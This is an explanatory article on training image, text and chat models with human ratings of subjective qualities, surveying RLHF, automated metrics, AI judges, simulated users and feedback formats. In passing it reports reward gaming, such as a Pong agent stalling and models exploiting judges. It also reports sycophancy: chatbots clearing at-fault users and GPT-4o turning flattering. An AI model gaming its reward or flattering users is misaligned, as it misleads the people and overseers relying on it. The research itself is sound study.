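# Training generative models on human ratings of subjective qualities

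## How human ratings enter the training of a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that produces new pictures, text, music or speech after training on a large collection of existing ones. People then rate what the model produces, and its developers use the ratings to change what it produces next. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) it is the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals. It is especially useful for qualities like beauty, humour or menace, because nobody can write a definition of them that a computer could check.

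The generator is the model that makes the outputs. A rater is a person who judges them, whether hired, volunteering or using a product. The generator has a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them little by little so that the outputs do better on some measure.

Most image generators first learn to remove noise from pictures, using a standard method described in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Developers mix random noise into a real picture and train the network to estimate how to get back to the clean version. After training on enough pictures, the network can start from pure noise and produce a plausible new image. But training reduces the error in that estimate, and as Xu and colleagues point out, this error does not directly capture composition, texture or style as people see them.

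Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts an already trained generator, and it is short compared with the initial training. In *Wan-Image*, Mao, Xie and colleagues (2026) report 713,000 training steps for the first stage of their image generator, 223,000 for a second stage at higher resolution, and 13,000 for fine-tuning on carefully chosen pictures. They then used human feedback because the generator still could not consistently produce what users wanted.

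The raters supply subjective judgements, which are judgements whose only standard is how people respond. For example, one careful rater may find a face frightening while another does not, and neither is wrong. In contrast, anyone can verify a sum, and a rater who accepts 17 + 25 = 43 has made a mistake.

People still agree about subjective qualities more often than they would by chance. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked raters to pick the best of four short texts, and conceded that such questions lack "unambiguous ground truth". When the researchers answered some of the questions themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They had designed the task and were trying to be consistent, so greater care would not have removed much of the disagreement, but they shared enough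 taste for a model to learn from.

### One round of the loop

Suppose a film studio wants its image generator to make frightening faces, the kind of picture on which the Nightmare Machine, an MIT project of 2016, collected votes from the public. One round of training might go like this:

1. The generator makes a few thousand portraits from prompts such as "a face at a dark window".
2. A website shows the portraits to raters, singly or in pairs.
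3. The raters answer a question about each one. It could be "how frightening is this, from 1 to 5?" or "which of these two is more frightening?"
4. Several raters see the same face and disagree, so the studio combines their answers. In the simplest case it takes an average: scores of 5, 4 and 3 become a 4.
5. The studio trains a second model on the faces and their combined scores. Given a new face, this model puts out the score that raters would probably have given it. It is called the reward model.
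6. The generator makes many more faces and the reward model scores them all. A training algorithm then shifts the generator's parameters, so that faces like the high scorers become more likely and faces like the low scorers become rarer.
7. The adjusted generator makes a fresh batch, and the raters look again.

Step 6 saves labor because it requires no new human ratings. The raters might judge a few thousand faces, and the reward model can then score millions.

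Developers train the reward model on faces paired with human ratings, without giving it a definition of "frightening", and adjust it until its scores come close to those ratings. They usually start with a large model that already processes pictures or text well and train it a little further, which is why a few thousand ratings can be enough. The model's scores are still only estimates of what raters would say, and they become less reliable for faces unlike any the raters saw. Step 7 is there because a generator that has changed a lot will produce such faces.

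*Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of the whole sequence applied to images. The researchers had Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, make about 27,000 pictures from prompts like "two green dogs on the table". Raters saw three pictures at a time and marked each as good or bad, or skipped it if it was hard to judge. They marked a little under half as good. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to fine-tune the generator. Nine raters then compared new pictures from the original and fine-tuned versions without knowing which was which. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine thought the fine-tuned generator had followed the prompt better. However, image quality fell slightly.

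In that experiment, "better" meant a closer match to the prompt. Judging whether a picture contains two green dogs is much more like checking a sum than judging whether a face is frightening. Lee and colleagues chose yes-or-no votes because the criterion was fairly clear, and they expected artistic or open-ended prompts to need richer answers, such as rankings. Their result is good evidence that the method works on images, but only weak evidence that it works for questions of taste.

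Xu and colleagues asked raters to give each image a score from 1 to 5 for qualities including lighting, colour balance and coherence of style, and another for freedom from visible defects. They trained a separate reward model for portraits, using ratings that focused on how attractive the face was and how real the skin and hair looked.

### Picking, predicting and changing

Using votes to choose among a model's outputs does not train the model, though people often describe such a model as "trained on votes". For example, the studio could generate a hundred faces, let raters vote for the scariest, and print the winner on a poster. The poster will probably be scarier as a result, but the generator is unchanged, so the vote won't make the next hundred faces more frightening.

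Alternatively, the studio could keep the votes and train a reward model on them, then use it to sort the next day's hundred pictures without asking anyone. This automates the selection but leaves the generator unchanged. Lee and colleagues also tried this method, called rejection sampling, in which they generated several pictures, kept the ones the reward model scored highest, and discarded the rest. It significantly improved the match to the prompt without any fine-tuning.

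The generator's unsorted faces change only when the studio uses the ratings to alter the generator's parameters. "Training the generator on ratings" should mean this, and it can be checked by comparing fresh, unsorted outputs from before and after, as Lee and colleagues did. A gallery of terrifying pictures that voters have already sifted is not a substitute for that comparison.

Developers can combine these arrangements or skip the middle one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* notes that some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, the best known, fine-tune on people's preferences without a reward model. Hand-picking can also change a generator if the developers then train on what they picked. Mao and colleagues, for example, filtered their fine-tuning pictures partly by hand.

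### From breeding pictures to predicting choices

People used their taste to steer a computer's output before any of these systems existed. In his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*, the biologist Richard Dawkins presented a program that drew "biomorphs", branching figures that could look like insects. According to the London Review of Books' review, nine numbers, which Dawkins called genes, determined the shape of each figure. The program drew a set of slightly mutated offspring, and the one the user chose became the parent of the next set.

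Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, applied the idea to a much wider variety of pictures. Each image came from a formula that gave a colour for every point on the screen, and the program mutated the formulas, for instance by replacing an absolute value with a cosine. The user looked at a grid of results and chose one or two to breed. Two years later, Sims turned the process into an exhibit. *Art and Electronic Media* describes a supercomputer showing 16 images on an arc of screens, while visitors stood on sensors in front of the ones they wanted to survive.

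This became known as interactive evolution. An ordinary evolutionary search uses a formula to score every candidate, and here a person replaces the formula. In the terms used above, this is repeated picking. The user's choices steer the next generation of pictures, but the program doesn't store the user's taste, so the user has to keep choosing.

Users also get tired. Evolutionary searches with a scoring formula commonly kept populations of 100 to 1,000 candidates or more, whereas Sims used 20 to 40, partly because of the practical limits of the interface and partly because success depended on opinion, so many different pictures might do. In *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Takagi (2001) surveyed about 250 papers, on everything from melodies to the fitting of hearing aids, and found that fatigue was the common obstacle. A search could usually run for at most 10 or 20 generations, which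 comes to no more than 400 judgements with 20 pictures on the screen. Sounds were harder to judge than pictures because a listener has to hear them one after another and remember them.

To reduce user fatigue, researchers tried to predict the user's ratings. Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, tried to automate Sims's process with a neural network fitted to the user's preferences. Other researchers estimated scores for 200 candidates and showed the user only the ten with the highest estimates. The results were mixed. Takagi reports that one method of arranging the display by predicted score did well in simulation but did not significantly reduce fatigue in real users, and that it was very difficult to filter out unmusical melodies with a neural network. Part of the problem was that users rated candidates relative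 to others in the same generation, so a 4 from early in the search and a 4 from late in it could represent different levels of quality, a difference the predictor had to treat as noise.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons instead to train software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without a formula for success. A person watched two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and said which was better, typically within three to five seconds. The researchers fitted a predictor to these answers using the Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses into scores. The agent trained on the predictor's scores while people compared more clips. In total, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

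In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour. A good backflip is hard to define in code but easy to recognise. For the Atari games, they estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing, so labour was no longer the overwhelming cost.

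Christiano and colleagues credited the basic approach to earlier work, some of it from 2012, and described their own contribution as scaling it up to large neural networks and much more complex behaviour. They also found that when people rated only clips from the start of training, and the predictor was fitted only to those ratings, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

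Ziegler and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, applied the method to language. They trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Raters made 5,000 comparisons for each style. The reward model then scored two million generated passages during training, about 400 for each human comparison. In the final test, raters preferred the fine-tuned model to the original in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 comparisons instead of 5,000 barely improved the results.

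Collecting new ratings during training, which had mattered so much in Pong, made no clear difference to these style tasks. It did help when Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarize online posts, where raters preferred the model trained with new ratings 71% of the time. How often new ratings are needed seems to depend a lot on the task.

Researchers also began training image generators this way in about 2023, and the experiment by Lee and colleagues was among the first. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes a series of reward models for images since then, each fitted to human preferences over a wider range of generators. It adds a reward model that accounts for how capable the generator is and how far its training has gone, because the Pong problem also arises with image generators.

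By 2026, a round of human feedback had become part of building large image systems. Mao and colleagues trained specialist raters in aesthetics and report that feedback raised their generator's win-rate score by 15% to 50%, depending on the type of picture. Xu and colleagues tested their model in an arena that ranks image models by Elo rating. It scored 78 points above the version they had started from, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 61 in 100 comparisons. Xu and colleagues rewarded following the prompt as well as beauty, so some of the gain may have come from images that matched their prompts more closely.

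## How human ratings differ from automated objectives

An image generator is usually trained on an automated objective before anyone rates its pictures. A computer calculates this objective without asking people during training. Automated objectives work well when a program can measure the goal directly, but for beauty, humour and fear, they can only measure something that correlates with people's reactions.

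### What a computer can calculate alone

The most basic objective is likelihood, the probability that a model gives to its training data. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. Its score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the words that came next, and training raises that sum. Predictions count equally whether the text is a shopping list or a ghost story. The model can still learn to write ghost stories because its training data contain many of them, but the objective does not favour frightening stories over flat ones.

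An adversarial loss trains two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to tell real pictures from generated ones, and the generator learns to make it fail. Pictures become more realistic because any visible flaw helps the discriminator. But a dull passport photo passes this test as easily as a terrifying portrait. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to text, rewarding a model when a judge cannot distinguish its replies from a real user's. Human evaluators found the replies more human-like than those from likelihood training, though a model could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

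Developers often use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to score how well a generated picture fits its prompt. CLIP turns the picture and the prompt into two vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. A better fit gives a higher score. CLIP has probably learned something about fear, since people write "scary" in captions, and a film studio that maximised the score might well get darker faces with more fangs. However, a picture of a rubber mask in a shop window also fits "scary face" very well, even if it doesn't scare the people who see it.

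An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels it, so a program can check whether the prompt "two green dogs on the table" produced two dogs and a table. The program can also confirm that a picture contains a man, a ladder and a bucket of paint. It can't check whether the accident about to happen is funny, because that depends on the man's expression and the angle of the ladder, and the detector has no label for it. Training a generator heavily to raise a detector's score can also damage the rest of the picture.

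Finally, some rewards are verifiable because a program can compare an answer with the known solution, or run code to see if it passes its tests. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) note that language models have learned new skills in mathematics, coding and search from such rewards. But a joke has no correct answer to check it against, and *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes comforting conversation as "inherently non-verifiable" for the same reason.

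Even when a task has a checkable result, an automated check can miss most of what people care about. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight. A program passed the AI agent if the company's database ended up in the expected state. The participants rated the same conversations on qualities such as efficiency, flow and whether they would use the agent again. Whether the agent passed was largely unrelated to these ratings.

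### Testing the metrics against people's choices

*Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether existing image metrics could predict what people liked. The researchers collected choices from a public Discord channel where people used Stable Diffusion. A user typed a prompt, a bot returned two to four images, and the user sent one back for refinement, which the researchers counted as the preferred image. This gave them 25,205 choices by 2,659 people among 98,807 images.

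Two of the metrics score whole sets of images, so the researchers compared the set of chosen images with the set of rejected ones. The Inception Score is high when an image classifier assigns each image to a category with high confidence and the images cover many categories. It was 16.27 for the chosen images and 16.23 for the rejected ones. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real images, showed no significant difference either. Wu and colleagues suspected that the underlying classifier responds more to texture than to shape, and so would be likely to miss a badly formed hand.

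Other metrics score one image at a time, so the researchers could use them to guess which image the user had picked. They tested these on 5,000 choices:

| Predictor | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 26.1% |
| Aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt | 31.4% |
| CLIP, the better of two versions | 33.1% |
| Human participants | 42.0% |
| Classifier trained on users' choices | 43.5% |

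CLIP predicted a person's taste 7 percentage points better than guessing, while other people did so 16 points better than guessing, so CLIP's margin was a bit less than half of theirs. The aesthetic predictor did slightly worse than CLIP, even though its developers had trained it on people's scores for pictures.

The best predictor was a version of CLIP that Wu and colleagues had trained further on about 20,000 of the choices, and its output is called the Human Preference Score. It predicted choices slightly better than the human participants did, but it had been trained on choices from the same community. In a second test, with pairs of images from two different generators, it agreed with people 61.5% of the time, compared with 56.8% for CLIP. People agreed with one another 63.5% of the time.

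These figures are old, and CLIP has done worse on newer images. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP matched experts' preferences in 52.6% of pairs of images from recent generators, compared with 50% for guessing. The second version of the Human Preference Score, which was trained on human choices, matched them in only 54.6% of pairs, so scores of this kind can go out of date too.

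### AI judges and written rules

Developers can also have a general-purpose model, called an AI judge, rate or compare outputs in place of a person, often using a rubric (a list of written criteria). As with an automated objective, no person rates outputs during training. People still influence the ratings, because the judge learned from text and pictures that people made, and people's preferences often shape the rubric.

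AutoRubric-T2I, which Kao and colleagues released in May 2026, derives its rubric from a small number of human choices:

1. The researchers take 256 pairs of images from a collection in which people have already chosen the better one. They favour pairs with a clear winner and a wide range of prompts.
2. A large model that processes both pictures and text receives each prompt, the two images and the human choice. It writes an explanation of why a person would prefer the winner, then turns the explanation into general rules. For example, one rule requires "all specific objects requested in the prompt".
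3. A smaller model acts as the judge. For every image and every rule, the researchers ask it whether the image satisfies the rule, and record the probability it gives to "yes".
4. A statistical method called logistic regression gives each rule a weight, so that the weighted total tends to be higher for the images people chose. A penalty on the weights pushes redundant rules to zero, and the researchers keep up to 20 rules with positive weights.
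5. The researchers find pairs where the total still favours the wrong image. The large model diagnoses what the rules missed in 16 of these pairs and writes new rules.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat for up to ten rounds, and the researchers keep the rules that best predict a separate batch of human choices. A new picture's score is then

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₂₀p₂₀,

where each p is the judge's probability of "yes" for a rule and each w is that rule's weight.

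The advantage of weighted rules is that anyone can read them. In one set, sophisticated lighting and colour had a weight of 1.52 and including all the requested objects had a weight of 0.50, so a picture could gain about three times as much from its lighting and colour as from containing what the user asked for. None of the published rules is about frightening or amusing the viewer. The closest is about conveying the emotional expressions that the prompt requests. It covers the emotion a picture depicts (expressed emotion), whereas a horror studio wants the viewer to feel an emotion (evoked emotion).

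On the expert-labelled pairs, the rules raised a small judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 62.5%, but a much stronger judge's only from 70.8% to 71.4%. A strong judge seems to apply most of these criteria without being told. Kao and colleagues also used the rules to fine-tune an image generator, and asked 30 graduate students to choose among four versions of each picture. The students picked the version trained with the rules 44.8% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance. However, the test covered only 20 prompts, and the students were judging how well each image satisfied its prompt.

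The researchers relied on more human judgement than the figure of 256 pairs suggests. They used an existing reward model to find pairs with a clear winner, and reward models normally learn from many thousands of human choices. They needed further human choices to decide which set of rules to keep.

AI judges have more trouble with long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, which compares AI judgements with those of human experts on texts averaging about 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Across 32 combinations of model and instructions, the judges matched the experts 56% of the time on average. They scored 67% when deciding whether the final answer to a problem was correct, and 58% when choosing between two pieces of creative writing, where guessing would get 50%.

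Giving the judges the correct answer raised their accuracy at checking answers from 55% to 82%, but creative writing has no correct answer to give them. Written criteria raised their accuracy on one set of research reports from 55% to 71%, but left it at about 58% for creative writing.

Some of the judges' mistakes had little to do with taste. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two creative texts, the judges' verdicts were inconsistent in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model. In another case, the judge gave 9.26 to a long report that covered topics around a chemistry question but had only a few sentences on the question itself. The human score was 5.87. Newer models may do better, but general ability does not seem to be enough. GPT-5.2 averaged lower on this benchmark than Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model.

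### Rewards from simulated users

Wang and colleagues had a chatbot comfort a simulated user and used that user's mood as the reward, rather than having an AI judge assess replies from outside the conversation. The simulator comes from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). It is a language model instructed to play a person with a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting to vent without getting advice. After each chatbot reply, the simulator works through a series of questions about how this person would feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The chatbot's reward is the final score divided by 100.

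Wang and colleagues trained a small chatbot on 500 such scenarios. Its average emotion score on the simulator's own benchmark rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the scores of the best commercial models of the time. But by default the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, simulated the user in both training and testing, so the result mainly shows that the chatbot learned to raise the emotion scores of users simulated by DeepSeek-V3.

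The researchers call these emotion rewards "verifiable", which is misleading because nothing outside the simulator confirms that a reply was comforting. The simulator follows a set procedure and records its reasons. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the emotion score and a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess relationships in counselling. However, DeepSeek-V3 completed the questionnaire in place of a human client, based on the thoughts it had written for the simulated user.

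Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*. They trained another chatbot by the same method and had three people rate its conversations without knowing which system produced them. The average rating rose from 2.3 to 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, so the training did produce something that human readers valued. However, the users in these conversations were simulated, so the study did not test whether the chatbot comforts real people.

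The preferences of simulated users also depend on whoever designed them. In the pool that Wang and colleagues used, 24.6% of the users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, varied this share from 0% to 50%. They tested the chatbots on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and the community votes. Before training, the chatbot cleared 34% of the people whom the community had found at fault. Training without any validation-seeking users left this figure unchanged, but each additional 10 percentage points of such users raised it by 3 to 4 points. The increase was nearly the same for people who explicitly asked for an honest answer. A pool of human raters could plausibly have the same effect, though the experiment tested only simulated ones.

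Simulated users are also easier to please than real ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which language models playing users were too predictable and cooperative. In the customer-service experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that 31 simulators gave consistently more positive feedback than their human participants. Some designers try to correct for this with written instructions. *EIBench* (2026) usually limits changes in the simulator's anger and trust to 8 points per turn, and tells it that "a single nice line" should not greatly reduce anger. This may make the simulator more realistic, but the reward then depends on the designers' ideas about how quickly people calm down.

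### The case for automation

Raters are slow and expensive, and fine-tuning needs a score for every output the generator produces. Kao and colleagues give the example of a training run with 10,000 prompts and four images for each. A person who took four seconds per image would need about 44 hours without a break, and training would have to pause while each batch was rated. An AI judge checking each image against 20 rules would need 800,000 calls, but these can run in parallel on as many machines as the developer can afford. Long texts take longer and cost more to rate. Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 for expert judgements of 640 reports, or roughly $3.50 each.

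Raters are also inconsistent. In the study by Wu and colleagues, two people comparing the same pair of images agreed only 63.5% of the time. A person's standards can also drift during a session, as Takagi found with interactive evolution. A fixed formula gives the same picture the same score every time. Developers can measure and correct for a formula's bias, but they can reduce the noise from random disagreement between raters only by paying for more ratings. AI judges fall in between, since their answers can change with the order of the options. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by asking in both orders and averaging the results.

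The strongest argument for predicting ratings with a model is that a studio usually wants to please an audience, and any single rater is a poor guide to what an audience likes. A model fitted to thousands of choices can average out individual quirks, which may partly explain why the classifier that Wu and colleagues trained predicted users' choices slightly better than people did. If so, a good prediction of the average opinion can be more useful than one more person's opinion.

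People can react to anything in a picture, including problems that nobody thought to write a rule for. An automated score can cover millions of outputs, but it measures only the qualities that its formula or training data captured. Human ratings and automated scores can also err in different ways. A rubber mask may score well with CLIP, and a long, well-organised text may score well with an AI judge without answering the question, while people are easily swayed by flattery.

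However, all the evidence that automated scores work for subjective qualities comes from comparing them with people's judgments, so a high fear score is wrong if the audience is bored. The classifier's 43.5% is the share of human choices it predicted, and the evidence for AutoRubric-T2I includes votes from 30 students.

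## Collecting ratings: questions, raters and signals

A film studio that wants frightening faces has to decide what to ask its raters and whom to hire. Both decisions limit what a reward model can learn. If raters vote only "scary" or "not scary", the votes don't show which face is the scariest. A rater who has seen two hundred faces that day may also have stopped reacting to them.

### Ways of asking

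The quickest kind of question to answer is yes-or-no, like the good-or-bad votes that Lee and colleagues collected. Almost anyone can answer it without training. But raters have different thresholds, so one may vote "frightening" for any face with fangs while another does so only for a face that would keep them awake. A face that barely meets a rater's threshold also gets the same vote as the most frightening face in the batch.

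A numerical scale lets raters mark that difference, but they use the numbers differently. Suppose Ana gives three faces 2, 3 and 4, and Ben gives the same faces 3, 4 and 5. They agree about which face is scariest and by how much. If the studio then has Ana rate half of its pictures and Ben the other half, Ben's half will look scarier even if the two halves are equally scary.

Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem, because Ana and Ben would both pick the third face over the first. *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in an online textbook on RLHF, reports that developers usually train on relative judgements and keep any ratings as extra information. However, a comparison has no absolute standard, so two dull faces produce a winner just as two terrifying ones do.

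A comparison also doesn't record how strong the preference is, so some developers ask raters for degrees of preference. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that doesn't allow ties. But Anthropic reduced each answer to "A" or "B" before training the reward model, so the training data didn't distinguish weak preferences from strong ones.

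Raters can also rank several outputs from best to worst. This produces many comparisons at once, but it is tiring, because four pictures make 6 pairs and ten make 45. Picking only the best one is easier. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to pick the best of four texts, and users of image generators such as Midjourney make the same kind of choice whenever they select one of several pictures.

None of these answers explains why an output won. The studio could ask for separate scores for lighting, realism and menace, or let raters write comments, mark the part of the face that looks wrong, or repaint it themselves. This feedback is more detailed but takes longer to give, and someone has to convert comments and edits into a form that a reward model can learn from.

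### How much an answer can carry

The format of a rating limits how much information it can record. A yes-or-no vote carries at most 1 bit, the amount it carries when both answers are equally likely. If raters say yes to 90% of the faces, the votes are more predictable and carry only 0.47 bits on average.

Four faces can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so a full ranking carries at most

log₂(24) ≈ 4.6 bits.

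The ranking also implies a result for each of the six pairs of faces. Six separate comparisons could carry up to 6 bits, because they have 64 possible patterns of answers, but only 24 of those patterns fit a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. In a ranking, putting A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so the six results are not independent pieces of evidence.

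Choosing only the best of four faces carries at most log₂(4) = 2 bits and implies three comparisons. Four yes-or-no votes, one per face, carry up to 4 bits, nearly as many as a full ranking. They can also show that none of the faces is frightening, which a ranking can't.

These limits assume that every answer is meaningful. In practice the studio wants to know how other people will react, and one rater's choice is an unreliable guide to that. If two people choose the same face in a fraction p of comparisons, and neither side is favoured overall, one person's choice carries this much information about the other's:

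1 + p log₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This comes to 0.19 bits at 75% agreement, about 0.05 at the 63.5% that Wu, Sun and colleagues found for pairs of images, and zero at 50%. A format that raises agreement can therefore be worth more than one that collects answers quickly.

### Comments, sketches and edits from designers

Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, tested this trade-off at Apple. They recruited 21 professional designers, with between 2 and more than 30 years of experience, to improve a language model that writes the code for web pages. Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each of four ways of giving feedback, in random order:

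- choosing the better of two screens, which the researchers call ranking
- writing a list of comments on one screen
- sketching, which meant drawing boxes or points on a screen and attaching a comment to each
- editing the screen directly in design software

The researchers turned all the feedback into pairs of a preferred and a rejected screen. The choices were already in that form. For comments and sketches, a language model rewrote the page's code to follow the designer's advice, and the new version counted as preferred. For edits, the designer's version counted as preferred.

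Six of the researchers then judged a sample of the pairs without knowing which screen was supposed to be better. Next, the team trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, used each model to fine-tune the generator, and compared the results in blind tests.

| Feedback | Screens or pairs covered | Agreement with the researchers | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two | 1,063 | 49.2% | Worst of all, below the original |
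| Written comments | 152 | 57.3% | No improvement |
| Sketches with comments | 181 | 63.6% | Best |
| Direct edits | 64 | 76.1% | Better than the original |

The designers made almost five quick choices a minute, but each edit took them about three and a half minutes. The quick choices made up the largest dataset but produced the worst model. By the formula above, each edit gave about 0.2 bits of information about a researcher's choice, and each quick choice gave almost none. The researchers suspect that sketches produced a better model than edits because there were nearly three times as many sketches.

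Designers also gave more specific advice when sketching than when commenting. In a typical sketch, a designer asked for larger text in one place, while a typical comment was that the screen had "poor information hierarchy", which is much harder for a language model to fix. Designers made an average of 2.7 points per screen when sketching and 1.9 when commenting.

For subjective work, edits and sketches are also less likely than choices between screens to give the reward model contradictory feedback. Two designers may both notice that a checkout page hides the total price, and one may colour the price while the other moves it. Both changes improve the page, but the same designers might well disagree if they had to choose between two flawed screens. An edit can also produce a design that the generator was unlikely to make by itself.

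The comparison was somewhat unfair to quick choices because designers had to choose between screens of similar quality. For each description, the researchers had generated 32 screens and kept the 8 with the best automatic scores. An edited pair includes a screen that a professional has deliberately improved, so the winner is easier to spot. The 49.2% therefore doesn't mean designers have no taste in common. The researchers were also the final judges, and they compared each pair of models only about 27 times.

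In a second test, the reward model trained on 181 sketched screens also improved two other generators. The judges preferred the better of the two to GPT-5, then a leading commercial model.

### When more detail does not help

Detailed feedback does not always work better than a single overall score, as *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found. The study used about 5,000 generated images, each of which nine people had scored from 1 to 4 for how satisfied they were with it. One reward model learned from the average score alone. Others first predicted up to twelve qualities, such as whether the image was distorted, bright or funny, and then combined these into an overall score.

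The simple model predicted human scores for new images better than the detailed model did, and its training data would have been cheaper to collect. But when people compared the pictures each model scored highest, they preferred the two models' picks about equally often. They chose the simple model's picture 25.6% of the time and the detailed model's 24.9%, and were unsure about the rest.

This is weak evidence against detailed ratings by people, because AI models supplied the scores for the separate qualities. Those scores may have been wrong, or the qualities may have been poorly chosen. To test the second possibility, the researchers invented a standard that depended only on whether a picture was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. Training on those three qualities now worked better than training on the overall verdict, and training only on other qualities worked much worse.

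The designers' sketches may have been more useful because circling a line of text shows what matters on that screen, which a researcher writing a list of qualities in advance has to guess.

Collins and colleagues also asked people to compare the pictures on one quality at a time. In 31.3% of answers, raters were unsure which picture was more distorted. They were unsure which was more disturbing in 83.2% and which was funnier in 98.6%. The pictures came from general-purpose prompts, so probably few of them were meant to be funny or disturbing. A studio that asks which of two office scenes is more frightening will mostly pay for "unsure" answers, so it needs pictures that differ in the quality it is asking about.

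The time raters spent also varied by question, averaging 56 seconds for distortion, 13 for humour and 53 for overall preference. Asking about a long list of qualities could take several times as long as asking one overall question.

### Feedback from people using a product

Companies with a popular product can collect feedback from its users instead of hiring raters. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative features and found that 32 had a way to give feedback. Thumbs up and down were the most common form. Companies almost always invited complaints, but asked for praise less often or in less detail. Feedback on images was much rarer than feedback on text.

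The researchers, who worked with eBay, then tested a prototype on 13 eBay users. Participants disliked most of the alternatives to thumbs, and one complained that a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray". Most liked having a short list of preset reasons and a box for their own words.

But they often disagreed about what a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to. Even with a single generated item on the screen, some thought they were rating that item and others the whole feature. This matters for a reward model because a thumbs-down for a slow or confusing app would count against the picture on the screen. Frik and colleagues recommend putting the thumbs directly below the output and labelling them, for instance with an invitation to share feedback on the image. They warn against the labels "Like" and "Helpful", which could steer people towards looks or usefulness and away from problems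 such as bias.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that only 1% to 3% of users give explicit feedback, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. Those who do may be unusually pleased, annoyed or talkative, so their votes may not represent other users' views. These votes can still have large effects. OpenAI named thumbs data as one contributor to a 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

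Some products have users choose between outputs instead. ChatGPT has shown users two replies side by side, and Lambert gives an example where the two were so similar that any preference would have been mostly noise. Choices in image generators are more natural, because picking a picture is part of using the product.

Companies can also look at what people do with an output, such as copying it, editing it or asking for another. This implicit feedback covers many more users than ratings do because it takes no extra effort from them, but it is ambiguous. Someone who asks for another frightening face may have hated the first one or enjoyed it.

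### Reading the mouse and the eyes

Chang and colleagues tried to predict preferences from mouse movements and gaze. Paid online workers asked chatbots about unfamiliar topics while a website recorded, about ten times a second, the position of the mouse and a webcam-based estimate of where the worker was looking. In roughly half of the tasks, workers saw two replies side by side and said which they preferred.

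Reward models that saw only the text matched the workers' choices about 55% of the time, and two general-purpose AI models did little better than guessing. Adding mouse and gaze data raised the reward models' accuracy to 64%. When the researchers fine-tuned eight language models on preferences predicted with this data, quality improved nearly three times as much as with text-only predictions.

Mouse data was more useful than gaze data overall, partly because people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long reply. For short replies, gaze was more informative. Mouse data is also convenient to collect because any website can record it.

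Eye-tracking equipment gives much more precise data than a webcam. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, used it to study 30 people who each compared 60 pairs of generated images. In the last second before a choice, people's eyes drifted towards the picture they were about to pick. The last place they looked predicted the choice 76% of the time, and other features of their gaze alone predicted it 68% of the time.

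Gaze is more useful for estimating how sure raters were than for predicting their choice, which adds little if they are about to press a key anyway. People who looked back and forth between the pictures more often tended to be less confident. Using the number of switches to classify choices as confident or uncertain was correct 66% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common answer. A developer could give the uncertain choices less weight in training, although the researchers did not test this.

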